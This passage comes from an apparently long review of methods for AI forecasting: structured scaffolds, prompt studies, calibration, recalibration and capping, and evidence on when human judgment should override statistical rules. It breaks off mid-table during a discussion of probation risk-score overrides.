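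In the second stage, the same agent proposes factors and checks them for double counting. Each factor must pass a scope check, for whether the base probability already covers it, and an independence check, for whether it has the same cause as another factor. The agent merges or drops factors that share a cause. In the third stage, it gives each remaining factor a multiplier, and code combines the multipliers with the base odds.

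In one of the published reports, the agent forecast whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. It assumed no drift in the price and a daily volatility of 1.53%. From an overnight price of $296.71, the shares needed to rise 1.1%, or 0.72 standard deviations, which gives a base probability of 23.6%. The agent then multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak index futures, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly failed to hold above $300, and by 1.12 for strong earnings and a share buyback. Its final forecast was 18.6%, and the shares did not close above $300.

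Three "deep research" agents, which search at length and write a report, put the chance at 75%, 45% and 43%. Arithmetic explains much of the gap. The agent that said 45% assumed a daily standard deviation of about 1% and a required rise of 0.7%. Those figures were enough to calculate a chance of about 24%, but the agent never did the calculation. It estimated 30% to 40%, then moved up to 45%.

The Apple report also shows how easily a check can miss double counting. Apple's overnight price was already 0.4% below the previous close, about the drop to expect from the fall in S&P 500 futures, so the multiplier for weak futures probably counted the same news again. Without that multiplier, the forecast would have been 21.2%.

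The first stage still requires judgment when the agent uses a quantitative model. For a baseball game between Seattle and St. Louis, the agent used a standard formula that compares the teams' win rates. With the raw rates, the formula gives Seattle a 34% chance. The agent moved the rates towards 50% because it was early in the season, which gave a starting estimate of 47%. That adjustment raised Seattle's odds by a factor of 1.7, slightly more than the factor of 1.6 the agent later applied for Seattle's better starting pitcher.

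### AuditForecast's accuracy by subject

Cao and colleagues tested three models on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, all within a week of the forecast. GPT-5.4 answered 562 questions from Polymarket and 220 from Kalshi, another prediction market. The table compares AuditForecast with the same model when it searches and reasons in prose, and with the market price when the agent made its forecast.

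| Questions | Prose forecast | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, shares | 0.1063 | 0.1265 | 0.0950 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrencies | 0.1599 | 0.1582 | 0.1257 |
| Polymarket, sports | 0.2538 | 0.2540 | 0.2517 |
| Kalshi, finance | 0.0588 | 0.0759 | 0.0524 |
| Kalshi, entertainment | 0.1276 | 0.1073 | 0.0943 |
| Kalshi, sports | 0.2258 | 0.2263 | 0.2119 |

AuditForecast had the best score in every row, but its gains varied widely. On Polymarket's sports questions it improved on prose by only 0.002, and its score was still slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. Its sports gains on Kalshi were larger. The biggest improvements came on cryptocurrency and entertainment questions. The entertainment questions included weekly streaming totals, which an agent can project from daily figures.

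Questions with a natural formula carry much of the weight in the overall averages. The published scores imply that about three quarters of the Polymarket questions were about share prices and more than half of the Kalshi questions were about finance. AuditForecast's base probabilities beat the market on share prices even before the agent added any factors, which makes that result less impressive.

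GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also did better with AuditForecast than with prose in every category, but on Kalshi both remained worse than the market price overall. On a third source, the FutureX benchmark, GPT-5.4's score improved from 0.1274 to 0.0922. That test used only 49 questions, and the averages imply that about five of them produced more than half of the improvement.

The scaffold also made the model less dependent on long reasoning. On 90 Polymarket questions, the prose forecasts got much worse when GPT-5.4 reasoned at low effort, while AuditForecast's stayed fairly stable.

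### What happened when parts were removed

Cao and colleagues tested the formula on 37 Polymarket events against a model that combined the factors in prose. In the same experiment, they tested versions with other parts of the scaffold removed or replaced.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0764 |
| Base probability alone, no factors | 0.0802 |
| Percentage points added instead of odds multiplied | 0.0807 |
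| Model combines the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
| No independence check | 0.0824 |

Every altered version that kept the factors did worse than the version that ignored them. If these gaps are real, factors help only when the agent screens them for double counting and a formula combines them. But each gap, like the one between formula and prose, could come from a single event, and because all the versions were tested on the same 37 events, one odd result could have hurt several of them at once.

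A larger comparison also suggests that the factors help modestly. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a price would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980 and the full method scored 0.0938. This improvement of 0.0042 is close to the 0.0038 from the smaller experiment. Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two statistical models trained on many kinds of time series, scored about 0.124 on the same questions when given a year of price history.

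The order in which the agent worked mattered more than the rule. When it searched first and then chose its model, it ran twice as many searches, and the base probability scored 0.0882, against 0.0802 when it chose the model first.

### A forecaster that revises its own summary

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster is inspired by Bayes' rule but doesn't use the formula. Kevin Murphy first described it in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (April 2026). At each of up to ten steps, the language model writes a "belief state" with a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It then picks its next search or submits its forecast. After each search, it rewrites the whole belief state, including the probability, by judgment. The belief state always has the same headings, like a rubric, but no formula links its contents to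 the probability. Murphy runs the process five times and averages the results.

In one run, the model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50% and fell to 5% after reading that renaming attempts usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding President Trump's executive order and stayed there for several searches. At the final step, with no new evidence, it concluded that the site used static maps that take years to update, and submitted 28%. The name did not appear. The other four runs did not include the reasoning about static maps, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%.

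Murphy tested the system on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025, restricting searches to pages published before each forecast was due. He reports scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. His system scored 73.3 using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cassi's system scored 70.8. A baseline with no language model, which used the market price where there was one and a historical base rate otherwise, scored 69.9. Murphy's was the only system in the comparison that beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin overall.

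He then removed the belief state and let the model search and reason without it. Adding it back improved Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash by 2.0, mostly on market questions. GPT-5.4 did 0.4 points worse with it, with a margin of error that just reached zero. The belief state also made the two Gemini models' runs agree more. On market questions, Pro's five probabilities typically had a standard deviation of 0.094 without it and 0.030 with it.

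Less noise can't explain most of the gain, however. A spread of 0.094 adds only about 0.002 to the Brier score of a five-run average, by the earlier formula for averaging, while the belief state improved Pro's score on market questions by about 0.02. Murphy suggests that the summaries may also lead to better searches, but he could not test this.

He also tried two ways of combining the five runs. One was a plain average. In the other, which he took from a system called the AIA Forecaster, another language model read the reasoning from all five runs and produced a final forecast. The plain average did better in early tests, so a fixed rule worked better than holistic judgment at that step, although the forecasts being averaged were themselves holistic.

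### The same evidence, combined two ways

Murphy next replayed the evidence from 80 questions and used a formula to update the forecasts. For each batch of search results, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen. In a separate request, it rated how typical they would be if the event were not going to happen. The formula added 0.5 to each rating to avoid zeros, then multiplied the odds by the ratio of the first rating to the second.

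The formula improved on its starting probabilities but fell well short of the model's own judgment. On the Brier Index, the starting probabilities scored 63.1, the best version of the formula 65.7, and the belief-state forecaster 70.4. These convert to Brier scores of about 0.136, 0.117 and 0.088, so the formula achieved roughly two fifths of the forecaster's gain from the evidence. Asking the model for a multiplier directly worked even worse, because the model exaggerated the weights and often got their direction wrong.

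Murphy raised each multiplier to a power α, a method called tempering, to correct for evidence that overlaps. Even for the best version, the best α was only 0.35. In the ceasefire example, that would reduce the combined multiplier from 2.4 to 1.36 and the forecast from 37.5% to 25.4%. For some versions that used raw search results, the best α was close to zero, which means nearly ignoring the evidence. He also chose α on the same 80 questions, which makes the formula look better than it is. Larger models exaggerate multipliers too. An audit of AuditForecast's factors found that GPT-5.4 overstated the multipliers far more often than it understated them.

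*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The model sees each piece of evidence without the others and labels which outcomes it supports and how strongly. A fixed table converts these labels into likelihoods. For some questions, one strongly supportive item multiplies an option's odds by about 5.7 before adjustments for the item's role and reliability. The model also labels each item's origin, and the system keeps only one item per origin. The starting probability comes from historical data where available, and otherwise from the model's estimate without any evidence.

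On the full benchmark of 347 tasks, all five models tested picked the right answer more often with LEAP than with a holistic forecast from the same evidence. LEAP's Brier score was better for three of the models, slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tied for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The most useful results come from 60 of the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, because Chen and colleagues varied the starting probability and the combining method separately.

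| | No starting probability | With starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads everything and forecasts | 0.2689 | 0.2510 |
| LEAP: one item at a time, then a formula | 0.2808 | 0.2057 |

LEAP did worse than the holistic forecast without a starting probability, but much better with one. Averaging two holistic forecasts to match LEAP's cost gave a score of 0.2497, which barely narrowed the gap. Keeping every item, including those from the same origin, worsened LEAP's score from 0.2057 to 0.2299, though the system had been dropping less than one item per task on average.

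The LEAP evidence is weaker than these differences suggest. Only 157 of the 347 tasks were forecasts. The rest were multiple-choice versions of research puzzles with known answers, such as identifying a cathedral from clues. LEAP also made two changes at once, reading the items separately and combining them by formula. It mainly reduced overconfidence, roughly halving the gap between confidence and accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not test whether recalibrating the holistic forecasts would have done the same.

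Several differences could explain why the formula won one comparison and lost the other. LEAP compared its formula with a small model that read everything once and answered, while Murphy used a stronger forecaster that revised its view over ten steps. LEAP's formula used ratings of separate items, and Murphy's used ratings of whole batches of search results averaging 7,500 characters. On questions about data series, Murphy's formula also started from 50%, so it depended on ratings of text for information that the belief-state forecaster could read directly from the numbers. The pattern resembles the human studies, in which formulas beat ordinary judges by more than they beat good ones.

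### How much comes from the base probability

The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that gains credited to a language model can come from the search, the combining step or an underlying numerical model, and that removing the language component sometimes leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it. Four tests have results detailed enough to separate the effect of the starting probability from that of at least one way of adding evidence to it. Brier scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

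| Test | Base probability alone | Evidence added by judgment | Evidence added by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 37 events | 0.0802 | 0.0815 | 0.0764 |
| Cao and colleagues, 369 price questions | 0.0980 | Not reported | 0.0938 |
| Chen and colleagues, 60 tasks | Not reported | 0.2510 | 0.2057 |
| Murphy, 80 questions | 0.136 | 0.088 | 0.117 |

For questions with a natural numerical model, most of the gain comes from the base probability. AuditForecast beat prose forecasts by 0.0117 on Polymarket, and its factors contributed about 0.004 in both tests that measured them. If that figure holds for the whole Polymarket set, the base probability accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and the factors and formula together account for the rest. The formula was measured by itself only in the test on 37 events.

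Murphy found something similar for data series. Language models handled raw economic and weather statistics from one database so badly that he submitted the output of a simple statistical method instead. For market questions, the market price was the most valuable single input. The rule for combining evidence matters more in LEAP, where it accounts for 0.045 of the total gain of 0.063, but only once the model has a starting probability.

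The base probability for a ceasefire has to come from a count of similar truces, because there is no volatility figure or betting price to use, and the designer must decide which truces are similar. Suppose the designer counts only truces between states and finds that 40% lasted 90 days, rather than 20%. With the same three multipliers, the forecast rises from 37.5% to 61.5%. Dropping any one factor from the original forecast would have changed it by less than 15 points.

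## Whether prescribed reasoning steps improve accuracy or only raise confidence

A designer can bring a base rate into a forecast without a formula by writing a prompt that tells the model to work out how often similar ceasefires have lasted and then adjust for the case at hand. The forecast is still holistic because the model chooses the probability. Such steps are the easiest kind of structure to add, since anyone can write them in a few minutes. They might make the forecast more accurate, or they might only make the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. Psychologists first tested both possibilities on people.

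### An hour of training for human forecasters

The best evidence that steps can help comes from the tournament whose rationales Karvetski and colleagues later scored. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that Tetlock's team ran in each of the tournament's four years. The team randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or a module lasting less than an hour, which taught them to look for comparison classes (similar past events that supply base rates), follow historical trends, average several estimates, use mathematical models where they exist and watch for common biases. Everyone then forecast events such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date.

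Trained forecasters did better every year, by 6% to 12%. Chang and colleagues used a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, training improved the average from about 0.21 to 0.19 in the first year, from 0.195 to 0.17 in the second, and by 0.01 to 0.015 in the last two years. The analysis covers only people who forecast more than 30 questions in a year, so it could overstate the benefit of training if training drove away less committed forecasters.

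It is harder to tell which steps mattered. In the first year, another group learned to imagine best and worst cases and question their assumptions, much as intelligence analysts already did. They improved by 11%, about the same as the 10% for the module on probability. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Comparison classes were the only principle with a significant link to better scores. The principles about politics, such as knowing the main players and their preferences, had no significant link as a group. The link for comparison classes may arise because better forecasters use them more often.

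Chang and colleagues also attribute part of the improvement in the first and third years to trained people updating their forecasts more often. In the third year, trained people made 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for untrained people. A prompt that a model reads once can't make it return to the question a week later and update its forecast.

### More material and more confidence

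In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists, a case study of a real man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and stated how confident they were. With five options per question, guessing would get 20% right. From the first instalment to the last, accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. The psychologists were no more accurate than the other participants.

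According to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), extra information raised people's confidence even when it did not improve their predictions. A 2008 paper by Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie found the same tendency when college football experts predicted game results.

Oskamp's judges received new facts, whereas a model that works through a list of steps without searching only writes more reasons based on what it already has. If those reasons affect the model as the extra pages affected Oskamp's judges, its forecasts should move further from 50% without becoming more accurate.

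### Thirty-eight prompts on a hundred questions

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this kind of instruction on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Some were about one-off events, such as whether Ukraine would regain Crimea before the end of the year, and others were about data series, such as the temperature at a French weather station.

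The plain prompt gave the question and asked for a probability, without news articles. Each of the other 37 prompts changed or added one thing. Some prescribed a way of reasoning, such as working step by step, starting from a base rate, imagining a debate or breaking the event into parts. Others offered a tip or told the model to take a deep breath. The models produced 14,781 forecasts. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, only a little better than answering 50% every time, so there was plenty of room to improve.

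No prompt was significantly better than the plain one in the main analysis, which accounted for the same questions and models appearing repeatedly. The largest estimated gain was 0.014, from asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. A simpler test found significant gains of 0.015 to 0.019 each for that prompt, one that started from a base rate, and one that had the model step back from the details. But this test overstates the evidence because it treats four models' answers to the same question as unrelated.

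Two prompts clearly made forecasts less accurate in both analyses. In the main analysis, telling the model to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the Brier score by 0.030, and a prompt called propose-evaluate-select worsened it by 0.033. These losses are about twice as large as the best prompt's gain, and larger than the gain people got from training.

### Where the Bayesian prompt lost accuracy

The Bayesian prompt also produced the boldest forecasts. They were 19.9 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. But bold forecasts are not bad in themselves, as the Brier score shows when it is split into two parts. If *d* is a forecast's distance from 50% (0.2 for a forecast of 70%), its score is:

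0.25 + d² − d, if the forecast leaned towards what happened

0.25 + d² + d, if it leaned the other way

The d² term is a penalty for boldness that applies whether or not the forecast moved in the right direction. The second term improves or worsens the score depending on whether the direction was right. The averages that Schoenegger and colleagues published are enough to estimate how much each term contributed to a prompt's result. The estimates are approximate because the models sometimes refused to answer and because the changes in score come from the simpler test.

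| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score | From boldness | From direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.4 points | | | |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.025 | +0.027 | −0.002 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | 17.5 | +0.028 | +0.015 | +0.013 |
| Step by step | 17.2 | −0.016 | +0.017 | −0.033 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 | −0.016 | +0.012 | −0.028 |
| Frequency in 100 cases | 15.2 | −0.019 | +0.010 | −0.029 |

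Bayesian reasoning made the language model's forecasts 6.5 points more extreme, but on balance almost none of that shift was towards the truth. This resembles Oskamp's finding in people, whose confidence rose with little gain in accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning made the forecasts nearly 4 points more extreme, mostly in the right direction, and the benefit outweighed the penalty for bolder forecasts. Propose-evaluate-select also made the forecasts more extreme, but on balance moved them away from the truth.

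Across all 37 altered prompts, those that produced forecasts further from 50% tended to score worse (correlation 0.36), but the link disappears without the two worst prompts (−0.10). So prescribed steps did not generally raise confidence while lowering accuracy. The Bayesian prompt did both, perhaps because the models counted overlapping evidence twice, though Schoenegger and colleagues did not test for a cause.

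They then combined the more promising prompts, added some from other researchers and from automatic prompt-writing tools, and included two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 new prompts was significantly better than the plain one. Only one was significantly worse in the main analysis, by 0.023, and it came from superforecasters. It told the model to state its odds, think of two or three related statements, give new odds supposing each were true, and then settle on final odds. This is close to the method of odds multipliers, except that the model combined the odds itself.

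### Newer models and optimised prompts

Results on later models mostly agree. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the Prophet Arena forecasting benchmark, compared the default prompt with one that told models to reason in a set structure. Brier scores did not differ significantly for any model. The paper suggests that the structured prompt mainly helped models summarise information they already had.

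Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of its own experiments, reports that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse in both of its prompt studies, although the samples were small. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that asking for a range before the final probability helped slightly. Asking for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened hurt accuracy by much more than that, worsening the score of OpenAI's o3, the best model in the test, from 0.135 to 0.199.

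Perhaps people are bad at guessing which instructions help a model. Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, therefore built a program that searches for better prompts automatically. He tested the best two prompts it found on 230 new questions, using a score on which always forecasting 50% earns 0 and matching the Metaculus community's forecast earns the maximum, 38.8.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | First optimised prompt | Second optimised prompt |
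|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The weakest model improved the most, and Wilson counts only its improvement as statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did no better with either prompt. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 were long and made it argue both sides of the question. They also helped o4-mini, another OpenAI model, but not Claude Sonnet 4.

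The gain for GPT-4.1 did not carry over to its first live test. In the autumn 2025 tournament, according to Metaculus, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points a question with the optimised prompt and 4.71 with the ordinary one, over about 350 questions. This may be because Wilson's program had rewarded prompts for matching the community's forecast, not for predicting what happened. The optimised prompt did better the next season. In the spring 2026 results, the optimised GPT-4.1 bot ranked seventh of 65 in-house bots, and no GPT-4.1 bot with the ordinary prompt appeared in the published top twelve (Metaculus, 2026).

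But even the ordinary prompt tells the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, and to put extra weight on the status quo. Wilson's results therefore compare a short list of steps with longer ones. In Kacholia's *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve on Forecasting*, nine models analysed their past forecasts and revised their own prompts, but this did not make them better forecasters either.

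### What tournament bots gain from their scaffolds

Full scaffolds do better than prompts alone. Metaculus's *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that in the first quarter of 2025, a hobbyist's bot that used only GPT-4o and its smaller version finished eighth, while GPT-4o with Metaculus's template finished 44th, second from last. The model still mattered more, since the same template won when it ran o1.

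By autumn 2025, nearly all entrants used a leading model and scaffolds made more of a difference. According to Metaculus, the top five scaffolded bots beat the same model without a scaffold by 5 to 11 points a question. On a yes-or-no question, that is the difference between giving 60% to the outcome that occurred and giving it about 63% to 67%. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, hence the estimate that a good scaffold is worth nine months of progress. Some of the five bots' lead was probably luck, since they were chosen for finishing at the top, but people in the field told Astral Codex Ten in July that nine months was by then an underestimate. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th in spring 2026, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*.

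A scaffold does many things at once, though. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve a question, and averages several runs. Any of these could produce the gain without instructions on how to reason.

Metaculus has tried to separate the effects of different forecasting methods by asking bot makers what they did and comparing the answers with their bots' scores. Thirty-nine developers answered its *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* for autumn 2025. Its *What AI forecasting strategy works best* (2026) reports correlations across 42 bots for the following spring. Metaculus calculated the autumn correlations for base rates and capping (setting a highest and lowest probability the bot may submit) among prize winners only.

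| Practice | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 | +0.02 |
| Capping forecasts | +0.48 | −0.03 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |

Self-critique and scenario analysis lost their advantage within a season. When Metaculus tested 33 features of forecasting bots in spring, these two made no visible difference. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with a bot's score (0.42), followed by checking similar questions and markets (0.34). Bots whose makers had concentrated on reasoning instead of research tended to do worse (−0.26). None of the 33 features was significant after correction for the number of tests.

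Such correlations can't show what caused a bot's success. A team with more money may buy a better model, run more searches and estimate base rates more carefully. Prize winners are over-represented because they had to answer the survey. A maker who ticks "base rates" may also have calculated them badly. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* (2026), the first theme among the 37 replies was that simplicity beats complexity, but many makers could not run controlled tests of their systems.

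Murphy's belief state is the best controlled case of added steps helping without a formula, though it helped two Gemini models and not GPT-5.4. Its steps were tied to searching. Steps that require a forecaster to look something up, such as a base rate or a missing fact, have a better record than steps that only tell it how to think.

### Does longer reasoning help calibration?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt prescribes any steps. Two 2025 studies reach opposite conclusions about how this affects confidence.

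*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same base, on six sets of trivia and exam questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one trivia set, an ordinary Qwen model's stated confidence missed its actual accuracy by 12.9 points on average, and a reasoning version missed by 4.2, although both answered about 72% of the questions correctly. Removing the parts of the reasoning where a model doubled back or tried an alternative made calibration worse. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence brought only limited gains. The figures for QwQ and Qwen3 are identical to three decimal places throughout the main tables, so the 36 comparisons may include one set of results twice.

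Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to guess the confidence labels that scientists had attached to statements in reports by the UN's climate panel, and varied how long one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could think. The model became more overconfident as it was allowed to think longer, and beyond a modest length its accuracy stopped improving and then fell. The best model without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 48.7% of the labels right, and the same model with search got 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than depth of reasoning. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of access to information, since a search can find the published report with the label included.

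The two results can both be true. Yoon and colleagues compared models trained to check their own work with models that were not, while Lacombe and colleagues gave one such model more reasoning time than it could use. The measurements also differed, since Yoon's models rated their own answers and Lacombe's guessed how sure a panel of experts had been.

Neither study involved forecasting, where the evidence is thin and concerns accuracy more than calibration. In Metaculus's spring results, models given the same prompt and news did somewhat better with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.94 points a question with a large thinking allowance and 6.20 without, and GPT-5.2 scored 8.62 on its high setting and 6.47 otherwise. The margins of error are wide, and the larger gap is equivalent to moving a forecast from 60% to only about 62%. Among the somewhat older models that Lu tested, o3-pro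 did no better than o3 despite using more computation (0.139 against 0.135, where lower is better), and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 (0.195 against 0.180). Too little reasoning can hurt, as it did GPT-5.4's prose forecasts in Cao and colleagues' test.

### Recalibration and capping

A designer worried about overconfidence can leave the reasoning alone and adjust the final probability. The crudest way is to cap it. Suppose a bot caps its forecasts at 95% and its model gives 99%. If the event happens, the cap worsens the Brier score slightly, from 0.0001 to 0.0025. If it doesn't, the cap improves the score from 0.9801 to 0.9025. The cap improves the average score if events that the model puts at 99% fail to happen more than 3% of the time.

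Metaculus's tournaments use a logarithmic score, under which capping a 99% forecast loses about 4 points each time the forecast is right and saves about 161 each time it is wrong. One misread question or stale news story can therefore cancel the gains from dozens of good forecasts, and Metaculus thinks this is why capping looked so useful in autumn 2025. Capping does not help a model that is overconfident at 80%.

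Recalibration adjusts every forecast. The commonest version, called Platt scaling, uses two numbers, *a* and *b*, fitted to a forecaster's past record:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, the rule takes the square root of the odds. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9, which become 3, or 75%. A forecast of 99% becomes 91%, and 60% becomes 55%. Murphy's tempering does the same to multipliers. A *b* above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremising. In the spring survey, bots that extremised tended to do worse (−0.30), though this could be chance.

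The measured gains from recalibration are as large as those from the best prompts. According to Metaculus, Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots in the first half of 2025 by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It can also change which forecaster appears more accurate. In one study of 177 Metaculus questions, a language model scored 0.0999 and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. After Platt scaling, the model scored 0.0934 and appeared to beat the crowd, but nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts.

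Correcting a model's probabilities using past results requires a record from the same model, because models err in different directions. The correction also can't separate cases that the model gave the same probability. Suppose a model forecasts whether 20 ceasefires will hold. It gives ten of them a 90% chance, and seven hold. It gives the other ten a 30% chance, and three hold. A correction based on these results would lower the 90% forecasts to 70% and leave the 30% forecasts unchanged, but it wouldn't show which ceasefires within each group were more likely to hold.

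| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the model gave them | 0.230 |
| Capped at 80% | 0.215 |
| Recalibrated, so that 90% becomes 70% | 0.210 |
| Not recalibrated, but the model learns of two withdrawals | 0.150 |

In the last row, the model has information that monitors have left two of the ten truces it forecast at 90%. It lowers both forecasts to 10%, and both truces collapse. Recalibration can't match that score because it has to give all ten truces the same probability, and 70% is already the best one.

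## When judgment should override the rubric

A correction fitted to past forecasts can't supply the news that monitors have left a truce. If the rubric has no factor for monitors, its fixed rule can't use that news, and a forecaster who learns it has to decide whether to overrule the rubric.

In an example from Paul Meehl, as Recht retells it, a table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday his leg is broken. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance near zero.

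Meehl agreed that judgment should override the table here. The broken leg is easy to verify, and it obviously makes a trip to the cinema unlikely, even without data on past professors with broken legs. Most facts that tempt an expert to overrule a formula are weaker evidence. A parole officer who distrusts a man's manner can't be sure that a colleague would see the same thing, or that manner has anything to do with reoffending. Meehl therefore wanted to score the exceptions too, by counting how often clinicians were right when they made one.

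### When an override pays

Suppose a rule gives a probability *p*, the forecaster replaces it with *q*, and the event happens in a share *t* of the cases she overrides. On those cases, her overrides change the average Brier score by:

(q − t)² − (p − t)²

A negative result is an improvement, so overriding pays when *t* is closer to *q* than to *p*. When the leg really is broken, *t* is 0. When she has only imagined an obstacle, *t* is still 0.9. If she always cuts the forecast from 90% to zero, more than half of her exceptions must be genuine for the cuts to pay. That share depends on how rare exceptions are:

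genuine share = e × s / [e × s + (1 − e) × f]

Here *e* is the share of cases that are real exceptions, *s* is the share of those she spots, and *f* is the share of ordinary cases she mistakes for exceptions. Suppose a broken leg, or something equally decisive, keeps the professor at home on 10 Fridays in 1,000, and she spots all 10.

| Ordinary Fridays mistaken for exceptions | Genuine share of her exceptions | Change in Brier score if she cuts to zero | Best forecast for the Fridays she flags | Change in Brier score if she uses it |
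|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | −0.0081 | 0% | −0.0081 |
| 1% | 50% | −0.0001 | 45% | −0.0041 |
| 2% | 34% | +0.0079 | 60% | −0.0027 |
| 5% | 17% | +0.0320 | 75% | −0.0014 |

Spotting every broken leg improves the forecaster's average score by only 0.008, because broken legs are rare. If she also mistakes one ordinary Friday in 100 for an exception, she loses almost all of that gain. If she mistakes five in 100, her average score ends up worse than if she had never looked for exceptions, by about four times that gain.

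The last two columns show a safer policy. If only one in six of her exceptions is genuine, she should cut the forecast to 75% rather than to zero. She needs a record of her past exceptions to work out that number. Without a record, small cuts are safer than large ones. In the bottom row, any cut of less than 30 points improves the score.

Overriding is much easier to justify when exceptions are common. If a factor missing from the rubric decides one case in five, a forecaster who spots every such case can misjudge up to a quarter of the ordinary ones and still do at least as well as the rubric. But when a rubric misses that many cases, adding the missing factor is better than relying on overrides.

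Neither the arithmetic nor the rule's own record can show how many false alarms real people raise. Manski and Sheshinski consider a planner who knows how often each of two treatments works. If one works for 60% of patients and the other for 50%, letting everyone choose could succeed for anywhere from 10% to 100% of them, depending on how well they choose. Only data on actual overrides can narrow that range.

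### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone they wanted. New workers stayed about 25% longer once a site had adopted the test, which matters in a job that half of them left within about three months.

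Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one ahead of a yellow or green. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying 6% to 7% less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it missed, those who overruled it most should have hired the best workers, not workers who left sooner.

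The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Yellows stayed 12% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and greens stayed 14% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a gap that could be chance. In the firms that measured output per hour, exceptions brought no clear productivity gain to offset the shorter stays.

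The data did not include job offers, so in some apparent exceptions the green applicants may have turned the job down. The result held, though, when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the pools with enough green applicants to fill every post. They also warn that a manager's private impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs. Comparing managers can't show that every exception was a mistake, since managers who made few exceptions may have chosen them well.

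### Overrides of criminal risk scores

US federal probation officers score each person under supervision on 15 factors. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person in one of four risk categories. Officers can change the category with a supervisor's approval. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) followed 259,571 people for two years. Officers changed the category of 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher one.

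The table shows how well the categories separated people whom police rearrested from people they did not, before and after the officers changed the categories. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested was in a higher category than a randomly chosen person who was not, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Reason for the override | People | Original category | After the override |
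|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offenders | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
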